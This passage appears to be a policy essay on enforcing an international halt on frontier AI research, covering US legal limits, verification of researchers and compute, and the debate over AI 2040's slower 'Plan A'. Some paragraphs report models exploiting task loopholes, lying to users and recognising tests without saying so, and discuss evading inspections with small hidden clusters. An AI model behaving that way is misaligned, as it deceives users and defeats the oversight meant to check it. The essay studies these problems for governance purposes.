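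A serious AI disaster would strengthen the government's case. So would a ratified treaty, because the president and the Senate would have formally accepted that the danger was real. But the judges in the Pentagon Papers case did not simply accept the government's view of national security, and judges in an AI case might not either. The government would probably do better asking a court to block one paper that described a major advance than defending a rule that covered every possible improvement to training.

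### Algorithms and weights

Bernstein's case is the main guide to how courts might treat AI software. The Ninth Circuit distinguished source code from object code, the version a computer runs, and did not treat object code as protected speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so it does not settle the question nationally.

Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. People write training algorithms in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects these algorithms. A model's weights are closer to object code, because they instruct a machine and researchers don't list them to express ideas to each other, so they probably have no protection. An opponent could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court cannot neatly separate what the model does from what it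 expresses.

If they are right, the law protects the algorithms that a halt most needs to control, those that make every later training run cheaper. The government could restrict the release of model weights much more easily, but many strong models are already public.

Restricting what software does is a partial way around this. Courts have often allowed such restrictions, even when they accepted that code can also express ideas. Mark and Scher cite rulings in favour of limits on software for breaking copy protection and for making untraceable guns. Another court let prosecutors proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. Courts allowed these rules because they targeted the software's function rather than an opinion. A similar law might restrict the distribution of a working program for efficient training while leaving people free to discuss the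 idea behind it. That would slow careless users down, but a skilled engineer could often write the program from the description.

A ban on performing an experiment should also be easier to defend than a ban on describing it. The First Amendment does not give anyone a right to use particular chips, and a training run is more an activity than a statement. This argument is strongest for large experiments and weakest for research that is mostly mathematics, because banning that research would come close to regulating thought and conversation.

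### Licences, funding and new laws

Licensing is easier to defend than secrecy. Mark and Scher compare it to the way regulators approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Even if a court decided that an AI licence restricted speech, the government could still justify it with the right safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing an application
- a prompt decision
- the right to challenge a refusal in court
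- a requirement that the government justify the refusal

The exemption clause in the November draft lacks most of these safeguards, so an American law that copied it would be open to challenge, at least where the activity counted as speech. Adding them would also help alignment researchers, who need a quick and predictable answer more than most companies do. The 90-day target for virus research is a reasonable starting point.

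The result of a lawsuit would also depend on what the rule restricted. If a rule applies regardless of a message's content, the government needs only an important purpose and a rule substantially related to it. If a rule depends on the content, the purpose must be compelling and the rule must fit it closely. Mark and Scher think that preventing AI disasters could meet the lower standard fairly easily and the higher one with more difficulty. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. That ruling might help a government trying to stop researchers from assisting a known illegal AI project. It would help less against a researcher who publishes openly, because the case concerned help to particular groups.

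Funding restrictions avoid more of the legal difficulty, since a government that declines to pay for an experiment has not forbidden anyone to speak. The government can also attach conditions that apply beyond the project it pays for. Under the 2026 virus policy, institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their life-science research and report dangerous privately funded work each year. A similar condition would give the government considerable influence over AI research at universities, but much less over the large AI companies, which do not depend on research grants. Companies that sell to the government might accept conditions to keep their contracts, but they could also decide that a better training method was worth more.

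A halt that bound private companies would therefore need a new law. The Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that a government agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and AI regulation would qualify. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of its powers. The Biden administration based part of its 2023 order on AI on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher consider that law a poor basis for restricting model releases or classifying research, and no existing agency has the authority to do either.

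Congress would also have to let the agency act quickly. A new federal rule normally goes through one White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of a month or more, and then a second review. Separate approval to collect information from companies can take more than six months. If somebody published another invention like the Transformer, the agency might still be collecting comments on its response when the first illegal training run started. Congress can waive many of these steps, and the usual procedure already has exceptions for military and foreign affairs, which might cover rules that carry out a treaty. But faster rules would give researchers less chance to point out that a definition also covered harmless work, as one did with the MERS studies.

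### Where the comparisons fail

Nuclear controls depend on restricting material as well as on secrecy. A group with a complete bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities that are hard to hide. Controls on advanced chips could similarly limit the largest AI training runs, but not small experiments. An inspector could therefore stop someone from using a discovery at full scale, but often could not stop them from making it.

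Knowledge about AI has also spread much further than knowledge about atomic bombs had in 1946. The basic physics was public by then, but the government had built the weapons in secret and controlled most of the engineering. In AI, the designs of leading models are often public, and so are the weights of many strong ones. Researchers also carry their experience from one company to another. A born-secret law could apply only to new discoveries, and thousands of people already know enough to make them.

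The largest difference is probably that private companies do most frontier AI research. The government ran the bomb programme and paid for most of the virus studies it stopped, so it could start by restricting its own employees and grant holders. AI companies have their own money and customers, and they would lose far more from a halt than a university loses from a suspended grant. Encryption is the better precedent here, and the companies largely got what they wanted.

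Companies often keep valuable methods secret from competitors, which would help a halt because the government would not need a prior restraint on a discovery its owner did not want to publish. But the company could still use the method itself. Szilard and his colleagues kept their results from an enemy while they helped their own side build the atomic bomb. A halt has to stop the discoverers as well as their rivals, so restrictions on publication would do little without restrictions on what the discoverers do next.

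## How compliance could be checked

To enforce restrictions on research, governments would need to know roughly what researchers were working on, and each would want evidence that its rivals were enforcing the same rules. Research leaves fewer traces than a large training run, so many of the checks would focus on people.

### Article IX and Scher's longer list

Article IX of the November draft would have each country assign a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work came close to the restricted areas, explain the rules to them, and punish people who broke the rules. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries and share the reports with the Research Controls division.

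The division would arrange checks across borders. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it, and each interviewee's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The division could also track where these people worked. The United States and China could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, including many alignment labs.

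Scher and colleagues take the idea of tracking employment from the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. The center relied on paying people rather than punishing them. A halt would put many capable AI researchers out of work, and governments could hire some of them for alignment research. But this would give inspectors more people to watch in the field where permitted and forbidden work are hardest to tell apart.

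One weakness of the system for reporting accidents is that the same agency could receive the reports and impose the penalties, and Article IX doesn't guarantee immunity to someone who reports their own discovery. The draft's whistleblower protections cover people who report violations or serious dangers, which may not include a researcher's own accident. An explicit promise of immunity for prompt reports would probably encourage more of them.

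Scher's 2026 paper expands this short list to 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight, including whistleblowing, search warrants and sting operations, would help find or deter secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five to the use of declared chips. The other three would limit the development or spread of dangerous models, algorithms and data.

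Some checks, such as rewarding whistleblowers, could start almost immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Lie detectors are much less promising, because scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher would use them only to prompt further investigation.

### How many people inspectors would watch

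Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI at thousands to tens of thousands. This comes from a set of rough estimates in the November draft:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, and one executive's guess of under 150 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors named by six companies, rounded up to cover others |
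| People attending top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance figures |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI and programming websites, students on a popular course |

A government could plausibly interview 5,000 people a year but could do little more than send guidance to a million, so the system depends on the skills for frontier research staying rare.

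Scher's guess that effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level has a weaker basis. It rests on the general observation that most people and companies obey the law and that investors leave fields that become illegal, not on data about AI researchers. For 5,000 people, such a fall would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 working full time. The upper figure is about the size of the group that supposedly matters most, but the two groups would not contain the same people. Those who continued would also have fewer chips and could not work together openly.

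### One alignment project, from plan to publication

Suppose an alignment team has a new method for training models to admit when they are unsure. It has worked on small models, and the team wants to try it in a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice the limit for runs that need no approval. The division has classified the project as controlled. No country has operated a system like this, so the steps below combine the rules in the November draft with mechanisms from Scher's paper.

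The team first registers its research question, method and proposed experiments for review. This takes some time and requires the team to reveal an unpublished idea to officials, perhaps including some from a rival country. Scher expects automated screening to be much faster than the ethics boards that review medical studies. Registration would also protect an honest team, because the division would be at fault if it approved a plan and later decided that the work was forbidden.

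The reviewers' main difficulty is predicting what the project will lead to. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgement by having experienced safety researchers score research proposals, then asking AI models which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. The best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human researcher's estimated accuracy was 77% on 92 pairs chosen because the preferences were clear. The researchers' agreement was only about 53% before they discussed the proposals. After discussion, it was 68% for the judgements they felt strongly confident about.

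The test was about which proposal was better. Judging which one a treaty would allow may be easier, but leaving the approval of plans to AI alone would still be unwise. Human reviewers would often disagree too, and an applicant's result might depend on who read the plan. Having reviewers discuss each borderline case before deciding would help.

Next, an AI system screens the team's code, experiment logs and research documents. Human inspectors might see only its conclusion, which would protect the team's privacy fairly well. The system would have to compare the code with the registered plan, because the whole project is a new training algorithm and a tool that only flagged such algorithms would be of little use. It could raise a false alarm whenever the team tried a variation, and researchers who have to explain every variation will probably try fewer of them. It could also overlook a small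 change that made training much cheaper. Scher adds that inspectors would need proof that the screening took place every time and that the AI doing it was competent and trustworthy.

A simple version of such screening already exists. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had one AI check each proposed experiment before another carried it out. A third AI later searched the records for cheating, and the researchers reviewed each flagged case by hand. But the third AI was looking for violations such as training on forbidden data, which are much easier to recognise than an advance in capability.

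The large run then takes place in a declared facility, where inspectors can read the training code and data and check the chips. MIRI describes three early tools for this. One distinguishes training from other work by a chip's memory and power use. Another keeps a coded record of everything that enters or leaves a facility, so auditors can later confirm the operator's declarations. The third reproduces a model's output exactly, to confirm that the operator ran the stated model on the stated input.

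Sources outside MIRI also emphasise checks on computing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models, and names computing power as one of the most promising things to check. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would put special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a facility that both sides had verified, where they could run checks without revealing private data. Scher thinks checks on chip use still need a lot of development.

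Such tools could show that the team was doing the run it had declared. Someone would still have to read the code to judge whether the run was alignment research, because training a model to admit uncertainty may use the same amount of power as training it to write better code. The main drawback for the team is having to wait for American and Chinese inspectors to sign, with no deadline and no right of appeal.

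Finally, reviewers read the results before the team can publish them. This adds another delay and prevents the team from developing its code in a public repository, as many computer scientists do. A reviewer might withhold a method that would help other alignment teams because it also makes chatbots more attractive, or approve a finding before its uses are clear. In 2022 a reviewer would probably have approved the study of induction heads, which helped other researchers design H3 nine months later. In the United States, a court might also consider compulsory review a prior restraint.

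Small errors would add up over these four steps. If each step stopped one in ten sound projects, about a third of them would be stopped at some point.

### How an unfamiliar method can reveal forbidden research

Someone who secretly found a better training method would gain most by using it in a large run, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore wants inspectors to check monitored runs for new methods that matter to frontier AI. Finding one would be evidence of restricted research, even if nobody had seen the research happen.

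For example, a company might apply to train a medical model with code containing an unfamiliar optimiser that needed only a third of the usual computation. The inspectors could not conclude that the company had broken the rules, because an engineer might have found the optimiser by accident. But they could refuse the run, ask for the company's records and interview the people who wrote the code.

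Registration would make this check fairer to alignment researchers. Under MIRI's reading of the approved-technique list, any new algorithm in a monitored run would look like a violation, even if it came from the alignment team. If inspectors could match the algorithm to a registered and approved plan, they would know where it came from. The draft doesn't connect the two systems, but connecting them would be fairly easy.

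Scher considers this one of the most useful mechanisms, although it can't reveal a method that people use only on hidden chips. It also works less well for data, because a better selection of text doesn't look like a new algorithm and inspectors may not know why somebody chose it. Scher suggests simpler rules, such as a limit on AI-generated training data, but such a limit could also restrict alignment methods in which a model produces its own feedback.

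Inspectors could also test finished models for improvements that the declared computation and methods don't explain. Such an improvement would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from how it was trained, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### Small hidden data centres

Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find and 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Many useful experiments need only about eight chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

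The November draft would let countries request an inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious gap, since those two countries have the most chips and researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher cites as a precedent, gives the inspected country no right to refuse, although no country has yet used the procedure.

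Some governments would refuse inspections even if they had nothing to hide, and a rival could not tell whether a refusal was hiding a violation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects this problem with military data centres and classified research programmes, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. However, those inspectors were counting missiles and warheads, which are much harder to move or hide than eight chips.

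Researchers may be easier to track than small clusters. Barnett notes that there are so few leading researchers that a government would have trouble recruiting them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Interviews and employment records are therefore useful for detecting such a programme, at least while it needs leading researchers.

### When AI systems can do the research

The November draft lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025, its drafters thought this was reasonably safe because those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence themselves. But if a model can do AI research, a permitted use of it can become forbidden research without any human expert taking part.

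*TasteVal* is the best available measurement of how close models are to this. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison:

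compute multiplier = computation the expert needed / computation the model needed

Both numbers refer to reaching the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert. An attempt cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for a human. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores were doubling only about every 15 months.

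The tasks were easier to check than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also did not test whether models could choose a problem worth solving. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the human submissions did either. The results suggest that models could already sustain the steady efficiency gains that a halt needs to slow, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could invent an advance as important as the Transformer.

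For a halt, the size of the experiments matters as much as the score. At the speed the drafters assume, forty hours on one H100 is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a seventieth of the limit for runs that need no approval. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run. Someone with a capable model and a small hidden cluster could then run such experiments without a leading researcher or a large data centre.

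Barnett concludes that rules aimed at human researchers would become far less effective, and that governments would have to monitor how people use models. Deleting the models would not solve the problem, because training produces many copies and nobody knows how to prove to another country that they are all gone. Barnett classifies creating such a model as almost impossible to reverse, and warns that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

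Scher describes several possible controls. Operators could filter what people ask models to do, or allow their chips to run only approved models. Governments could also keep new models weak at research, perhaps by limiting code to 5% of their training data. This would also make the models worse at ordinary programming, and it wouldn't affect existing models. AI companies already filter some requests for dangerous help, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily filter requests for AI research too. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filter covered every relevant chip would be much harder.

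Filters would also hinder alignment researchers. The tasks in *TasteVal* include alignment problems, such as modelling human preferences and defending against hostile prompts, as well as training language models from scratch. Designing good experiments takes similar skills in all of them. A filter that blocked help with AI research would therefore deprive alignment researchers of a very useful assistant, and a filter with an exception for alignment would have to recognise alignment work from a few messages. Registered teams could perhaps use an unfiltered model inside a monitored facility, where inspectors could review what it did.

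### Surveillance and repression

The most intrusive of Scher's mechanisms would put monitoring software on researchers' work devices or require researchers to work in secured buildings without their phones. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might even consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could misapply them.

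Scher prefers mechanisms that reveal little. Whistleblower programmes involve almost no surveillance, and automated reviews could pass information to a human only when they found a likely violation. Scher also thinks monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. That is true of a model working alone, but a filter on a public chatbot also monitors people, because it scans what users write. Checks could therefore expand from a few thousand researchers to everyone who uses AI.

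Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than the treaty would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse of the treaty, Scher and colleagues would share control among countries, define officials' powers narrowly and be open about how officials use them. They also note that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research.

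This is a reasonable argument for choosing a halt over an uncontrolled race, if those are the only options. It doesn't show that any particular check is acceptable, and existing surveillance is a poor reason for more. The burden would differ between countries. A researcher in a democracy could challenge an abusive official in court. A government that already imprisons its critics would gain a list of technically skilled people and a legal reason to question them. Even the rule that lets a government oversee interviews with its own researchers could discourage them from reporting its secret project.

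### Would the checks only delay the outcome?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring that a moratorium needs. Barnett agrees that leaders are unlikely to accept it today, but thinks they might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

Rendall and colleagues also make a more basic objection, that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, whatever the treaty's terms. They think it may be more feasible to steer AI towards forms that favour defenders. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always favour the attacker, and attackers may strike before new defences are ready.

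The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, so the objection depends on how much progress would continue despite them. If research effort fell to 10% of its former level and progress fell in proportion, a gain of 3× a year would become about 1.12×. It would then take about 57 years, instead of 5.7, before a training run at the treaty's ceiling could match Grok 4.

That would give alignment researchers a long time to work. But the calculation assumes that progress depends on human effort, and a few hundred people could do far more with many copies of a capable model than without them. The delay a halt could provide may therefore depend more on how capable the models already are when it begins than on how well inspectors watch researchers.

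## Whether alignment research needs stronger models

A halt could give alignment researchers decades to work, but only with models no stronger than the best that existed when it began. If those models are enough for alignment research, governments can keep the limits on training low. If they aren't, somebody has to train stronger ones for that research, and the halt would have to permit some of the development it is meant to stop.

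### Belrose's argument

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the 2023 debate about a pause, Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers need stronger models. People almost never get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and watch again. Belrose thought a pause would break this loop, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which developers could already align fairly well.

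Belrose also considers alignment and capability research almost inseparable. The essay's examples of recent alignment progress include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), models that judge answers against written principles, and small models trained on text from a larger, well-behaved one. Someone could object that these methods aren't really alignment advances because they also made AI more capable. Belrose replies that this overlap shows how hard the two kinds of research are to separate. If the best alignment methods also improve capability, a ban on capability research may stop alignment research too.

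The historical evidence comes from the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when alignment researchers had no system resembling a general AI to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments with simple game-playing systems. Belrose treats this period as an earlier "pause" and thinks it produced very little. MIRI, which led the theoretical work, has said that its efforts failed. Belrose expected that during a new pause, plausible but false ideas would again become accepted because nobody could test them.

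Belrose was also more optimistic about alignment than most supporters of a pause, because developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training calculates how to adjust each weight to improve the model's score, and Belrose argues that a model can hardly trick this process. A secret plan to harm people wouldn't improve the score, so training would tend to remove it.

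One commenter on the essay wrote that several people had already called the need for larger models "suspect", and asked whether Belrose thought a global limit on large models was impossible or just undesirable. In a note added to the essay, Belrose argues both that governments probably couldn't agree on such a limit and that the institutions needed to enforce it might lead to permanent tyranny.

### What researchers have learned since 2023

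The history is less one-sided than Belrose suggests. RLHF, the most successful alignment method, was already working on language models by 2019, during the supposed pause. It worked only once better models were available, which supports Belrose, but those models were still weaker than GPT-3.

A halt that began now would also leave researchers in a quite different position from 2019, because they could keep experimenting with the strong models that already exist. The 2023 argument was about stopping at GPT-4. Researchers have since had over three years of stronger models, so they have already gained much of what Belrose feared they would lose.

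Those stronger models did reveal new problems. Jailbreaks aside, Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned. Belrose regards jailbreaks as a separate problem because even a well-meaning person can be manipulated. Later models have exploited loopholes in their tasks, lied to users and recognised tests without saying so. Belrose therefore seems to have been right that researchers learn from stronger models, but wrong that alignment was keeping up with them.

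The argument about training looks weaker now. Training removes a hidden tendency only if that tendency lowers the model's score. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and score higher, so training might strengthen the habit. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found signs of such recognition that the model's output didn't reveal. This shows that good scores can coexist with relevant internal activity that isn't visible in the output, though not that the model had harmful aims. Anthropic could find this activity only because it had access to the model's internals, which supports Belrose's more general claim that such access is a great advantage. Developers would keep that access during a halt.

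How much researchers need a stronger model depends on what they want to learn. Olsson and colleagues got their best evidence about induction heads from very small models, and the largest models in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment were still far from the frontier. Neither project needed a frontier model, although both left some doubt about whether their results hold for frontier models.

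Researchers have more trouble studying what will happen once a model is more capable than the people supervising it. Supervision may fail in ways that never occur with weaker models. Researchers can imitate this by having non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, but they can't be sure the imitation is close enough. But the same doubt would remain at every level of capability. Someone could always argue that the next model will reveal something important, and each model trained for that reason would also bring dangerous systems closer.

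Belrose also predicted that safety research would need government approval because of its possible effects on capability, and that this would slow it much as drug regulation slows medicine. This prediction seems more likely to come true than the previous one. The 2014 pause on virus research gives it some support, since officials cleared the mouse studies quickly but left about half of the stopped projects waiting until the pause ended.

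### A slowdown instead of a halt

The main alternative to a halt is to let AI advance slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes in detail a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. The nonprofit calls the plan "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises its main measures as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

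According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the plan starts with the two countries agreeing to pause capability research temporarily. Development then resumes under supervision. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that the aim is research at a regular pace, with progress every year but no "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve AI very quickly. A second, nearly total pause comes around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost every task, according to *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of the scenario. The plan's authors hope that by 2040 people will have AI systems they trust enough to put in control.

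By 2035, the largest training runs in *AI 2040* would reach 10^32 FLOP, a hundred million times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Alignment researchers would have a series of increasingly strong models to study and could check each one before developers trained the next.

Plan A would also restrict algorithms. It aims for most improvement to come from larger training runs, because inspectors can count chips but can't stop people from using an idea they already know. It distinguishes ideas that spread easily, such as a new network design or a better optimiser, from advances that are hard to copy. The second group includes huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, chips and software designed together, and methods that help only in very large runs. Regulators would steer companies towards this group. This makes sense if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, since a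 method that works only on a million chips is of little use to someone with a hundred hidden chips.

The authors reject a complete and lasting pause for two reasons, according to the same summary. They expect it to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. They also think a longer pause gives secret projects more time to succeed. However, in a discussion of the plan, one author at the AI Futures Project called a complete pause a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

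A slowdown can collapse too. The plan relies partly on the threat that if one country breaks the agreement, the others can destroy its data centres, though they would expect to lose their own. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this threat probably wouldn't deter anyone. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to choose between racing and a response that led to the loss of both countries' data centres. That loss would be immediate and certain, and the response might not stop the United States, which could copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere first. If the plan failed in 2034, countries would start racing again with far larger data centres and much stronger models than they would have after a failed halt. They would also know more about alignment, and the case for the plan depends on that knowledge being worth the extra danger.

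### Total research transparency

Article VIII asks officials to decide in advance which research is too dangerous, whereas Plan A would have them monitor all AI research and decide as they go. Under what Plan A calls "total research transparency", companies would have to publish their AI research, but not their models' weights, so that governments, competitors and outside researchers could see what research was being done.

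According to the supplement *ai 2040 transparency plan*, governments have to decide who may see the algorithms, who gets live access to data centres, who knows about experiments still running, and how long each group waits for the information. The supplement calls the deal between the United States and China "trustless", meaning that each side can check the other's behaviour without having to take its word.

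*AI 2040* gives an example of how this would work. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from fairly little data. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice the results. An urgent argument begins about whether to allow more of it, since the technique would be worth a great deal of money but could also be dangerous. The drafters didn't need to foresee continual learning and list it in advance for this debate to happen.

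*total research transparency would be nice* calls openness the main way countries under Plan A would decide what to regulate. This would be much easier for alignment researchers than Article VIII. They wouldn't need to guess how a committee would classify a project, and other teams could check their safety claims and build on their results.

Openness doesn't settle disagreements, however. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure to resolve a dispute like the one about continual learning, short of destroying data centres. The MIRI draft at least names a body to make the decision, but gives it few criteria.

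Regulators might also be too slow. One critic imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about new training data but leaves out too much for others to reproduce the work. Academics feel that the company's model has become smarter, though standard tests don't show it. The US regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method, no catastrophe has followed, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The critic guessed that such a system could slow progress by no more than a factor of two. That would reduce the standard estimate of a 3× gain each year to about 1.7×, which still compounds to 243× over ten years.

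The plan also predicted that openness itself would slow research, since a company that must publish its discoveries can't profit from keeping them secret. This is doubtful, because Google published the Transformer freely and many researchers want to publish for the recognition. A company could also profit from being first, even with competitors close behind. According to a commenter in the same discussion, Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the plan, conceded on a podcast that the main slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation. Governments would therefore still have to restrict research, with total research transparency as a supplement.

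The greater worry is that openness would spread capability. The authors admit that under their plan nobody would try to keep algorithms from spreading, and that any secret project would get a new paradigm immediately, with no way to undo it. Critics add that people could apply new techniques to models whose weights are already public. The policy would also be hard to reverse, because people would still know what they had read even if governments later stopped publication.

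How much this matters depends on how likely somebody is to find a method that needs little computation. According to one reply in *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, such sudden discoveries have been rare, and there is no reason to expect them to become more common under the plan. The Transformer is only a partial counterexample, because eight chips were enough to invent it but not to build a powerful AI with it. The past rate may be a poor guide, however, once AI systems do much of the research.

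One reader wanted the opposite policy, under which only researchers with security clearances would see advanced work and passing it on would be a serious crime. An author replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, but was open to them if governments were willing. Another commenter pointed out a problem with sharing research only between the United States and China. If inspectors from both countries saw an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other knowing. The MIRI draft has the same weakness, since American and Chinese inspectors would both read the code for monitored runs.

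### The November 2025 exchange

People were already discussing an outline of Plan A when MIRI announced its draft in November 2025. A supporter of Plan A replied that alignment might need a halt of decades, but that MIRI sometimes wrote as if this were certain. The supporter considered a ban on AI research a mistake because it would badly slow alignment research, and if alignment turned out to be easier, much could depend on how far that research had progressed by then.

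The supporter's main point was that alignment research needs more than time. It also needs computation, money, talented people, and smarter AI systems to study and to use as assistants. The supporter wanted to find out which models were safe by testing whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them, and then to work on the most capable models that carried very little risk. MIRI should say how much it values an extra year compared with an extra year with smarter AI.

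One can make the comparison more exact. Suppose alignment research under a halt runs at a fraction r of the speed it would have under a slowdown, and the halt has a chance q of collapsing each year. An open-ended halt then lasts 1/q years on average, so it provides as much alignment research as r/q years of the slowdown. *AI 2040* describes a delay of ten years. If that delay held for the whole period, the halt would produce more alignment research only if:

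r / q > 10

At half speed, the halt's chance of collapse would have to be below 5% a year, and at a quarter of the speed, below 2.5%. Nobody knows how fast research would go or how likely a collapse would be. The supporter reported that the agreement often broke down in several war games of a halt, which suggests that the chance of collapse could be high, though players in a game have less to lose than governments do. The slowdown could also collapse early, which would make the halt look better. The formula also counts only research and leaves out the danger of spending a decade with much stronger models.

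One commenter replied that researchers could ask for more computation when they needed it. If a team at DARPA, the US military's research agency, were stuck for lack of computation, it could apply to the governing body. If independent experts confirmed that only more computation would help, the body could provide a data centre for that team. The commenter thought large experiments should be exceptions, and believed Plan A was designed to make them routine.

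This seems workable for a government laboratory with a well-defined experiment. It would help a small alignment group much less, because the draft's exemption clause has no criteria or deadlines. It also covers only the need for computation. A team that wanted to study a model more capable than any existing one would have to ask the body to let somebody build it.

Another commenter doubted that the stronger models would be safe to use. The commenter expected any agreement to take at least a year and more likely three, by which time AI would already be about as capable as was safe. The commenter thought researchers could do a lot with models of that level by finding better ways to use them, but didn't believe that anyone could build AI systems able to do a whole research project, or fundamentally smarter assistants, without unacceptable danger at scale.

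A year later, the first part of that reply looks reasonable. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 already designs well-defined AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. A halt that started now would leave alignment researchers with far better assistants than they had in 2025, provided that filters against capability research didn't block alignment work too. Those assistants make a halt less of a setback for alignment, but also more urgent, because the same models could help people break the ban.

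The two sides are closer than they first appear. Both expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and the MIRI draft would let an international body relax the limits. The supporter pointed out that once this body approved new models, the world would be more or less following Plan A. The two sides still disagree about what evidence should be enough for approval. The supporter would accept a good argument that safeguards could contain a model even if it were misaligned. Those who favour a longer halt want to understand the model's goals much better, because they expect containment to fail against a system smart enough to be useful.

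### Could AI systems solve alignment?

Plan A depends heavily on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work of human alignment researchers. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* proposes aiming for AI just capable enough to automate both AI development and ongoing technical safety work. People would make sure these systems were aligned, then by default hand the rest of the problem to them.

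The attraction is that people would only have to align a system of roughly human ability. That system could then help align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Under Plan A, many people would also have years to study such systems before handing anything over.

MIRI's first objection to relying on AI for alignment research is that nobody yet understands the problem well enough. If Anyone Builds It's *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares a joint research institute to a group of alchemists. A large group of them can no more turn lead into gold than one can, and the best plan they can all agree on still won't work. By the same argument, thousands of copies of an AI system that learned alignment from what people have written about it may just produce more wrong answers. Alchemy did eventually give way to chemistry, largely through experiments, which could be used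 as an argument against MIRI. But alchemists could survive most failed experiments, and MIRI doesn't expect people to survive a failed attempt at superintelligence.

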